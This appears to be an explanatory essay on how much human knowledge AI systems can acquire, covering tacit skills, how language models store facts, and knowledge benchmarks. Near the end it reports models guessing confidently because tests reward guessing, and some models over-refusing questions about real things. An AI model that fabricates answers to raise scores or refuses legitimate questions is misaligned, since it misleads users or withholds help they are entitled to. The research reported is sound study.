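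In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021), Collins explains one thing that went wrong. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and this laser depends on very sudden changes. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built the same frame at home. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that copying the frame could work even if nobody involved understood inductance, much as Tukanoan cooks can make safe bread without knowing about cyanide.

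*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this knowledge if nobody knew the length of the lead mattered. The objection matters less to whether AI could reproduce what was passed on, because the laboratories passed on a method that included the frame, and a system that described or built the frame correctly would have reproduced that method.

The study is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than it first appears, because scientists deliberately left some of the missing information out of their articles. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another said that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. One source laboratory also gave visitors equations for the shape of the electrodes and the mistaken impression that they needed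 very precise machining, which one group found impossible. A second group filed theirs roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also says that he picked an unusually suitable field, because it was new and experimental, and that he can't rule out somebody building the laser from publications alone.

The importance of a short lead is no longer tacit, because Collins has published it several times and a language model can read about it. Collins and Thorne accept that relational knowledge in general can be made explicit in this way, but they argue that research keeps producing more of it, and that scientists discuss it before they publish it. The delay can be long. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories first managed in 1999 to repeat a measurement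 on sapphire that Russian scientists had made 20 years earlier, and that at least part of the delay came from a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

The obstacle to AI acquiring relational knowledge is a lack of data. A model could in principle learn any particular item once someone records it. But a system that learns only from records will always miss whatever laboratories and workshops have worked out most recently.

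### In the body

Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider leaning at an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius for a given lean, while doubling the lean halves the radius at a given speed. Nobody calculates this while riding. Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might, and that this part of cycling is therefore "not quite so tacit after all".

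*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that a robot's success can't change how a person knows something, and that Collins is describing the task rather than anyone's knowledge of it. That seems right about people, but coverage is about whether a system can perform correctly, so the task matters here. In 2025 the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory in Massachusetts, demonstrated a riderless bicycle that had learned through trial and error in simulation, without instruction from a cyclist, to ride, balance while stationary and jump onto obstacles.

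Few manual skills can be described by a formula, and many are hard to simulate, so roboticists also train robots by imitation. In a common method, a person operates the robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. A network then learns to predict the next movement from the current image, much as a language model learns to predict the next token, so the operator never has to explain the skill.

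In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, mainly at Johns Hopkins University, published results for SRT-H, a surgical robot that learned in this way from demonstrations on pig organs, with short captions naming the steps. Its task was the 17-step part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. It completed the task on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen before, and corrected its own mistakes. It also coped when the team changed its starting position or stained the tissue with a dye that looked like blood. But it was slower than an expert surgeon, and the organs came from dead animals, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. The test also covered only one part of one operation, so we can't infer from it how well the robot would do on another.

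Another study from that year used far more video and far less demonstration. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 to predict what happens next in more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained it on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could connect the arm's movements with their effects. In two laboratories that had contributed none of those recordings, the model used an arm to pick up a cup and put it where a picture showed in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. The model could therefore work in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar objects, but only on tasks that a toddler can manage, and its performance depended on the camera's position.

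Both results are evidence against the claim that performance skills cannot be encoded, but they don't show that robots can learn most of these skills. Part of the difficulty is a lack of suitable data. The web has an enormous amount of video of people using their hands, but video doesn't record how hard they press or what they feel. A video of a cook kneading manioc dough, for example, doesn't record the resistance she uses to judge when it is ready. Recording that requires sensors or a remotely operated robot, and each hour of data takes an hour of someone's time.

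Hardware is also part of the difficulty. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979 that the skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres. A robot with a simple gripper and a camera can't use information it can't sense, even if the training data contain it. Engineers can build better hands, so neither difficulty looks permanent.

Denning gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who cannot tell a pupil how to produce a beautiful sound. He grants that a robot might watch and imitate the violinist, but replies that it still couldn't grasp how the musician feels while playing. He may well be right, but a robot that played the piece beautifully without feeling anything would have reproduced the skill that the pupil came to learn. The lack of feeling would count against coverage only if it made the playing audibly worse.

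### In a community

*Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains that Collins locates collective tacit knowledge in society rather than in any one person's head. People draw on it by living among others who have it. In traffic, for example, a cyclist has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, and the cues differ from one country to the next. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so machines have learned some of this knowledge. But their developers can train them on recordings of millions of kilometres of traffic, and most communities aren't so well documented.

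Collins's best example comes from gravitational-wave physics. He sent a small group of physicists a paper by a university professor who attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but they all declined to follow it up. Collins and Thorne list the reasons: the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of achievement, he and the journal seemed to cite the same few people, and both the style and the hostility to relativity struck them as those of a crank. The physicists had learned what to ignore through years of conversation with colleagues, not by being taught rules. Collins and Thorne say that language models are not invited to join the groups where these conversations happen.

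Several of these reasons don't seem especially hard for a machine to apply. A system with retrieval can look up an author's record and count how often a journal's contributors cite each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources. They say physicists still wouldn't want statistics to replace judgement, because new ideas always start out rare in the literature, and a filter based on frequency would reject the good ones along with the bad. That is a fair objection to a crude filter, but the physicists were using something close to one when they rejected a paper because they had never heard of its author. One of them admitted that he might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

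Language is a harder case for the sceptics. Its rules are a standard example of collective tacit knowledge, which Collins ranks as the hardest kind to make explicit, yet language models learned them from text. Collins has changed his position somewhat since his 2019 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*. According to a review by Baum (2020), the book argued that deep learning was fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence, especially in language. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) still says that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society, but allows that future models might acquire an equivalent through speech and recognising objects. By 2026, Collins and Thorne said of spoken conversation that "the potential is there".

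They imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists, with whom Collins spent 45 years. It would lack their general apprenticeship in physics, but so did Collins. They also think letting models learn from everybody's conversation would be dangerous, because scientists keep their discussions reliable by limiting who takes part. This is an objection to training models carelessly, and it doesn't show that they couldn't learn this way.

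Trial and error worked for the bicycle but is less help here. It can replace human teaching when a machine can tell whether it has succeeded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster, because he thought grandmasters see the whole board in a way that nobody could turn into rules. Programs first won by calculating far ahead. Later ones learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which they could do because the rules of chess determine who has won. It is just as obvious when a TEA laser works, since its beam can make the laboratory wall smoke. There was no such test for the early gravitational-wave detectors. Collins told Physics Today that he couldn't tell which of them worked, because that was what the physicists were arguing about.

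To learn many social norms, an AI system would need feedback from the people who follow them. It could rehearse a funeral a million times in simulation, but only the mourners can say whether it spoke out of turn. It would also need to keep learning as their customs changed. The obstacle to acquiring collective knowledge is therefore data, particularly access to the conversations and corrections that happen among people who know one another. Transcription software already records many business meetings, which suggests that recording is no longer difficult, though getting a community to agree to it may be.

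## How much of what it reads can a language model retain?

Even if every community agreed to record its conversations, a language model trained on the recordings would keep only its weights, not a copy of them. A passage that the model reads only once usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce the passage's contents later.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts through training. They used OLMo, a model whose developers had published its training data and several partly trained versions. They resumed training from these versions and added short invented passages to the ordinary text, including one about political reforms on Mars under a leader called Zorgon. No other document described these reforms, so anything the model knew about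 them must have come from the added passages.

When the model first reaches the passage, it gives "Zorgon" a very low probability, and training shifts the weights to make the name more likely after those words. Chang and colleagues saw the probability jump over the next few training steps. It then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because each later batch of text shifts the same weights for reasons unrelated to the passage. If the fact appears again before the gain disappears, the next gain adds to what remains of the last. After enough repetitions, the right name becomes the most probable continuation and the model can state the fact.

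Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval between a fact's appearances exceeds some threshold, a model will never learn it, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this threshold from models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, so nobody knows what it is for today's much larger ones. Larger models may well be able to learn facts that recur less often, since the 7-billion-weight model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one did. The gain did not depend on how much text a model had already read.

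*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes another disadvantage for long-tail facts, those that appear in very few of the training documents. A model can often reduce its average error more by guessing what is typical than by memorising the exception. For example, "peasant" is a good guess for the occupation of somebody born in 18th-century France, but it is wrong for a person with a different occupation whom only one page describes. Such guesses are one source of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and help to explain why hallucinations are so often plausible.

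Repetition may not be enough either if the wording never changes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce them almost perfectly. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, it answered 9.7 per cent of questions about the other half correctly. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in a different order, the score rose to 96.6 per cent.

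To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could tell almost nothing about the employer from the model's state at the name. The model could predict the employer only after reading the earlier sentences, as if it had learned that anyone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, so it could not answer a question that supplied only the name. When the sentences appeared in varying order, the name was the only reliable clue to the employer, and the model learned to associate the facts with the name.

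Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model rewrite rare but important documents before training. Faithful rewriting may determine whether a model can use the facts in those documents, even though it adds no new ones. Training on several biographies of some people also improved a model's answers about people who had only one. So a model may more easily recall the only page on a village's irrigation rota if the web has many differently worded accounts of other villages' rotas, although nobody seems to have tested anything that specific.

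### Bits per parameter

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, however good the training. Researchers express this limit in bits per parameter. A bit is enough information to answer one yes-or-no question, and a parameter is another name for a weight.

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can retain by using more invented biographies, whose information content can be calculated. A birth city picked at random from a list of 200 contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information, and a birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities contains about 16. All the facts about one person total 47.6 bits. The researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, then used each model's errors to calculate how many of those bits it had learned.

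After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Several different network designs reached about the same limit. After 100 exposures, the models held about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one mention of the fact, so a single pass through the web may give a model a million exposures to the capital of the United States.

The other text in the training data also mattered. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, each mentioned less than once on average. At 100 exposures, this reduced the models' capacity for the facts under test by a factor of 20. Even at 1,000 exposures, capacity was slightly lower than after 100 exposures without the extra text. Allen-Zhu and Li call this text junk, a term that fits the many serial numbers on the web, but a page about an obscure village would have much the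 same effect on training. Facts that appear once are hard to learn, and on this evidence they also make models slower to learn more common ones. Highly repetitive junk did no harm. Starting each useful document with a special marker, much like the name of a trustworthy website, reduced the drop in capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with up to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries exactly 11 bits, and no string helps to predict any other, so a model that predicts the strings better than chance must have memorised something about them. The amount memorised is how much shorter the shortest encoding of the data becomes with the model's help. As the researchers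 increased the amount of data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the model.

| Training data | Exposures to each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies in varied wording (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1,000 | 2 |
| The same | 100 | 1 |
| The same, with seven eighths junk | 100 | about 0.05 |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | Until the models stopped improving | 3.6 |

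The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count anything that helps to predict a string, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and facts inside English sentences, and learning to write the sentences probably uses some capacity too. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that further training could get their models to answer questions about most of what they had stored. Two bits is therefore the better figure for usable facts, though it assumes far more exposures than most facts get. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) still uses both results as points of comparison.

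All of these measurements come from small models. A model with a trillion parameters is 2,000 times the size of the largest one in the biography experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides an indirect check at realistic sizes. Li tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts that a model could not work out for itself, such as the year a minor museum opened. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

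According to Li, better training can fit a method such as long division into fewer parameters because it is a rule, while the museum's opening year is arbitrary and has to be stored. The paper is a preprint by one author at a company. Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which must make the link between size and knowledge look tidier than it is. That probably matters less for the comparison between old and new models of equal size.

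### Would the web fit?

A model with one trillion parameters can hold 2 × 10¹² bits if each parameter stores 2 bits. The effective stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens, according to the estimate in an earlier section. At 4 bytes a token, and assuming that a byte of ordinary prose carries about 1 bit of information because so much of it is predictable, the stock contains 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is 600 times what the model can hold, though this figure is calculated rather than measured.

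Other reasonable inputs don't change the conclusion. The distinct text alone, perhaps 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, is still 100 to 400 times more than the model could store. If each parameter holds 3.6 bits instead of 2, the original ratio falls from 600 to about 330. Storing the whole stock at 2 bits per parameter would take 600 trillion parameters, and the largest open model that Li tested had 1.6 trillion.

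So no current model can contain the public web word for word. Models do store some passages verbatim. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models recite more of their training text when they are larger, when the data contains more copies of a passage and when the prompt is longer. But these passages can only be a small part of the training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about one bit for every 500 tokens.

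The calculation doesn't rule out storing the distinct facts, because so much of the web is repetition. A sentence giving someone's full name and date of birth takes up about 45 bytes, or 45 bits on the assumption above. If a thousand pages repeat the fact in different words, they take up 45,000 bits, but the date itself still contains only 16 bits of information. Leaving out the names, six facts about a person take 47.6 bits, so 2 × 10¹² bits would hold six facts each about 42 billion people, roughly five times as many as are alive.

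The number of bits needed to store the distinct facts on the web is much harder to estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold. This is a judgement based on a count of about 20 billion words, since nobody has extracted the facts and measured them. But Lu and colleagues, according to Li, calculated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise the facts in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, after 100 passes through them. Longer training might reduce that number, because recall in their experiments was still improving after several hundred passes. If the estimate is even roughly right, though, Wikidata alone would fill a very large model, which also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and its other tasks.

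### Rare facts

Models lose rare facts long before anyone can establish whether their weights are full. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as a factual question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. This held for several sets of questions and for models with up to 176 billion parameters, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions about the rarest facts.

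Those models are now old, but later studies found the same pattern in stronger ones. *Head-to-Tail*, as its title suggests, compared popular with obscure subjects, and *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's accuracy declined steadily from one to the other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, went further and fitted a formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of papers to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked the references against bibliographic databases. For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, the average quality of the references followed

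quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of papers on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Size and topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in the scores.

The formula adds the logarithms of the number of parameters and the number of papers on a topic, so a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the Llama models' score by about 0.22, while a tenfold increase in papers raised scores by about 0.08. By calculation from these figures, a model needs a little over twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the literature. However, the models could choose which references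 to give, so their scores reflect the papers they remembered best on each topic. A typical paper would be harder to recall, which may help explain why this increase is so much smaller than the many orders of magnitude given by Kandpal and colleagues.

Smith and colleagues suggest the formula arises from interference. A network has to represent more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also picks up traces of others. Frequent mentions of a fact strengthen its signal, and a bigger network reduces the interference. They say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

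One of Li's examples shows newer models recalling obscure facts that earlier ones could not. For three years Li has been asking new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 three leading models could name challenges from several years. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had between 10 and 50 citations. Many computer scientists fit that description, and the web covers their field unusually well.

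### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact may be able to produce it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when they gave a model the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than random words.

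The reversal curse follows from next-token training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence giving the director's name before the film trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. This hardly matters for a famous director, because other pages put the film first, so the curse mostly affects rare facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare.

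The order in which a text presents facts could affect how well a model recalls a good deal of practical knowledge. A handbook of herbal medicine may list each plant's uses under the plant's name, but a patient starts with a complaint and wants to know which plant treats it. A model that learned the handbook in its printed order might describe the plant correctly but fail to name it when someone describes the complaint.

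Researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one such test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, compared with zero for Llama. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that such methods work, provided that training at some point makes the model predict the name. But when they examined the models' internal representations, the two directions appeared to be stored separately, with little sign of a single fact that the model could read either way. If so, a model that can answer both questions may need more storage for the same fact.

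It isn't clear how badly the curse affects the best current models. Another part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023, later updated) shows that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed at this sort of reverse search in May 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced both, and their developers may have used some of these remedies.

### What retrieval can repair

Retrieval avoids the storage limit by keeping the documents themselves. At 4 bytes a token, 300 trillion tokens take up 1.2 million gigabytes, which would fit on fifty 24-terabyte hard disks. A single mention of a fact can be enough, since software can find the only page that contains it. The order in which a sentence presents the names also matters much less. With the sentence about Daphne Barrington in its prompt, a model can usually identify the film's director. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on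 how many relevant documents were in the training data, and recommended it for facts that few documents mention.

The system still needs the right query to find the right document. Someone who searches for how to stop cassava tasting bitter will probably find pages that recommend boiling, which does remove the bitterness. The page on cyanide turns up only if the person, or the model that writes the query, already suspects that bitterness isn't the main danger. So retrieval works best when the model's weights already contain at least a rough idea of what to look for. It is also poorly suited to questions whose answers are spread over thousands of documents. To find out which of SEVA's 8,600 farming practices different villages had invented independently, a system would have to read the whole collection rather than the ten best search results, which is possible but slow.

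Retrieval gives the model more evidence, but the documents may also disagree, and the model still has to judge between them. A search on why Tukanoan cooks leave manioc to rest for two days could return both Henrich's account, in which people copy the practice on faith, and Dufour's remark that they like the taste. A model that counted pages would favour whichever version more people had copied. It would do better to ask who had watched the cooks, who had measured the cyanide and who was only repeating somebody else. Often that information is in the documents, or in others that the system could fetch, but sometimes it isn't, as with the gravitational-wave physicists who knew from years of conversation which papers to ignore.

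Retrieval also can't help when there is no document. The elderly Neerugantis' knowledge of Bengaluru's lakes is not in any index, and neither is the last brickmaker's recipe. A search for either will still return something, perhaps a general article on lake restoration or a method for a different lime brick. A careless system might then give the reader the recipe for the wrong brick instead of reporting that it found no record of the right one.

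## What do tests of knowledge show about coverage?

Only someone who knows the right brick recipe will notice that a model has given the wrong one. To measure how much a model can reproduce, researchers therefore ask it questions whose answers they already know and report the share it gets right. Coverage is the share of a stated body of knowledge that a model can reproduce, but nobody has a list of all human knowledge from which to draw the questions.

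### The missing denominator

Suppose somebody had a list of one part of human knowledge, say ten million facts from reference books, and tested a model on 600 of them picked at random. If the model gets half right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about 0.02, and the 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 4 percentage points. So the model can probably reproduce between 46 and 54 per cent of the list. The margin would be nearly the same if the list had only ten thousand facts.

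The sample gives no information about anything that isn't on the list. Let w be the share of the relevant knowledge that is on the list, s the share of the list that the model can reproduce, and u the share that it can reproduce of everything else. Then

coverage = ws + (1 − w)u

and the 600 questions estimate only s. If s is 90 per cent and the list contains half of the knowledge, coverage could be anything from 45 to 95 per cent, depending on u. Asking 60,000 questions instead of 600 would cut the margin on s to a tenth but would barely narrow that range.

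Nobody can supply w for human knowledge as a whole, partly because so much of it is unrecorded and partly because knowledge has no clear units from which to calculate a share. The Tukanoan method of making manioc bread could be one item or half a dozen, and it isn't obvious whether judging the texture of the dough should count for as much as knowing the name of a river. Weighting knowledge by how often people use it also gives a different total from weighting every recorded custom equally.

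Test designers get around this by choosing a list and describing what is on it. This is sensible, but their scores then apply only to that list, and few designers draw questions from it at random. They keep the hard questions because easy ones no longer help compare models once every model can answer them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 leading models scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, gives this as the reason for building a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the test in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, including ecology, law and classical ballet.

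Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, submitted questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Software put each proposed question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these.

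The rules also excluded matters of interpretation and open-ended questions, such as how to tell when bread dough is ready, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. One accepted question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Because of this selection, a low score on the exam doesn't mean low coverage of the subjects. GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent, but the questions were chosen partly because it had failed them. Suppose two models can each answer 80 per cent of a pool of questions, and their gaps are unrelated. If designers keep only the questions that model A misses, A will score about zero and B about 80 per cent, though they did equally well on the full pool. This effect could explain some of the early rise in scores, but probably not much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which weren't used in the selection, also scored below 14 per cent, so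 the questions were evidently hard for that whole generation of models.

Scores have risen quickly since then. On the questions without images, o3-mini had the best result in early 2025, at 13.4 per cent. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of that year, but in February 2026 *Watson & Holmes* still put the top of the public leaderboard at only about 38 per cent. By September 2026 the best published result on the text-only questions had reached 61.4 per cent. In the same month the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest listed score, 80.2 per cent. Refining the set presumably removed doubtful questions, which alone would raise most models' scores, so the 80.2 per cent isn't a further rise from 61.4.

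Many of the questions have doubtful answers. Reviewers did not have to check a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues then reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 per cent when one dissenting reviewer was enough for an answer to count as disputed, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. They estimated a rate of 15.4 per cent for the whole public set.

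An expert's disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But if all of the disputed answers were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score only about 85 per cent. A score well above that would suggest either that most of the disputed answers are right or that the model had learned the official answers, including the mistakes.

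### Recall without reasoning

About 45 per cent of the text-only questions are mathematics, according to *ReThinker* (2026), so a model can gain a lot on the exam by reasoning better without knowing more. The questions are original, so the answer to a mathematical one usually hasn't been handed down, although the methods for reaching it have. A model that solved all of the mathematics would need to answer only 30 per cent of the rest to reach 61.4 per cent. The overall figure doesn't show whether a model reached it this way.

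The first results show the same ambiguity. o3-mini, which had the highest overall score, correctly answered 18.6 per cent of the mathematics questions but only 5.2 per cent of the text-only humanities questions. Four models with lower overall scores did better on those humanities questions.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring recall alone. The researchers, who work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these fields partly because together they account for 44 per cent of wages in the United States. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The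 models cannot search or consult documents, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A partly correct answer or a refusal to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. When the index launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The table gives four of Jackson and colleagues' results. The shares of wrong answers, and all the index values except the first, are calculated from their accuracy and error rates.

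| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or no answer (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 | about −10 |

For coverage, the first column of figures matters more than the last. Claude 4.5 Haiku scores better on the index than GPT-5, despite giving less than half as many right answers, because it declined to answer far more often. A program that refused every question would have ranked fourth on the index. The index is a good guide to whether a model's statements can be trusted, but it poorly reflects how much the model can reproduce.

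Even the 39 per cent doesn't measure coverage of the 42 topics, because Jackson and colleagues also tested their questions on models and used the results to keep the set difficult. All the models in the table date from 2025 and have stronger successors, so their scores are best read as a record of that time. The comparison between kinds of model should stay valid for longer. Some models that did well on the company's general index of ability, such as gpt-oss-120b, did badly on the Omniscience Index, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model, did the reverse. Models with more parameters gave a larger share of right answers, but they weren't reliably less likely to give wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

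A model can reason well and still recall facts poorly, because better training can compress methods but not arbitrary facts such as the heating value of coal coke. A developer can therefore train a small model intensively on mathematics and programming, where software can check its answers, so that it becomes good at reasoning but has little room for facts. Such a model might work very well when given the relevant page, though Jackson and colleagues point out that it may search badly if it doesn't recognise the acronyms in a question.

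### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models make up answers instead of admitting that they don't know partly because of pre-training. If a fifth of people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't retained one can only produce a plausible date.

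The rest of their explanation is that developers then tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and leaving a blank earns zero. The model therefore gets the best average score by always guessing, even when p is tiny.

If a model gains one point for a right answer and loses k points for a wrong one, guessing with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The Omniscience Index sets k at 1, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to half a point, which would move the threshold to one in three. The penalty helps only if the model also has a fair idea of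 how likely it is to be right.

The models in the first round of Humanity's Last Exam were poor judges of whether their answers were right. Phan and colleagues asked them to state their confidence in each answer and compared it with how often they were right. The root-mean-square gap was more than 70 percentage points for every model, so the models were nearly always sure of their answers even though nearly all of those answers were wrong. Guessing can also raise scores on the exam. About 24 per cent of its questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so picking at random on those questions could earn nearly 5 per cent overall. Several of the first scores were lower than that.

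*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests for guessing more directly by asking models about things that don't exist. Its software cut up real terms and names and recombined the parts. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". Another result was "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text, which left over 60,000 invented terms and names. Any information a model gives about one of these is false, so no answer key is needed.

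Jung and Gonen tested six widely used small models on the whole set. The models answered that the thing existed 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it did, and supplied a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant, probably because the second question implies that there is something to explain. Rates varied widely between models, from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, averaged over question types. On smaller subsets, Jung and Gonen also tested larger and more specialised models, 21 in all, and found that neither size nor training in medicine or law reliably helped. None of the 21 came out in 2026, so the rates may well be lower now.

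The models that most often refused to discuss invented things also tended to refuse more often when the thing was real and common, so caution reduced coverage. Jung and Gonen also read 64 refusals closely and found that 17 per cent contained false claims about something related.

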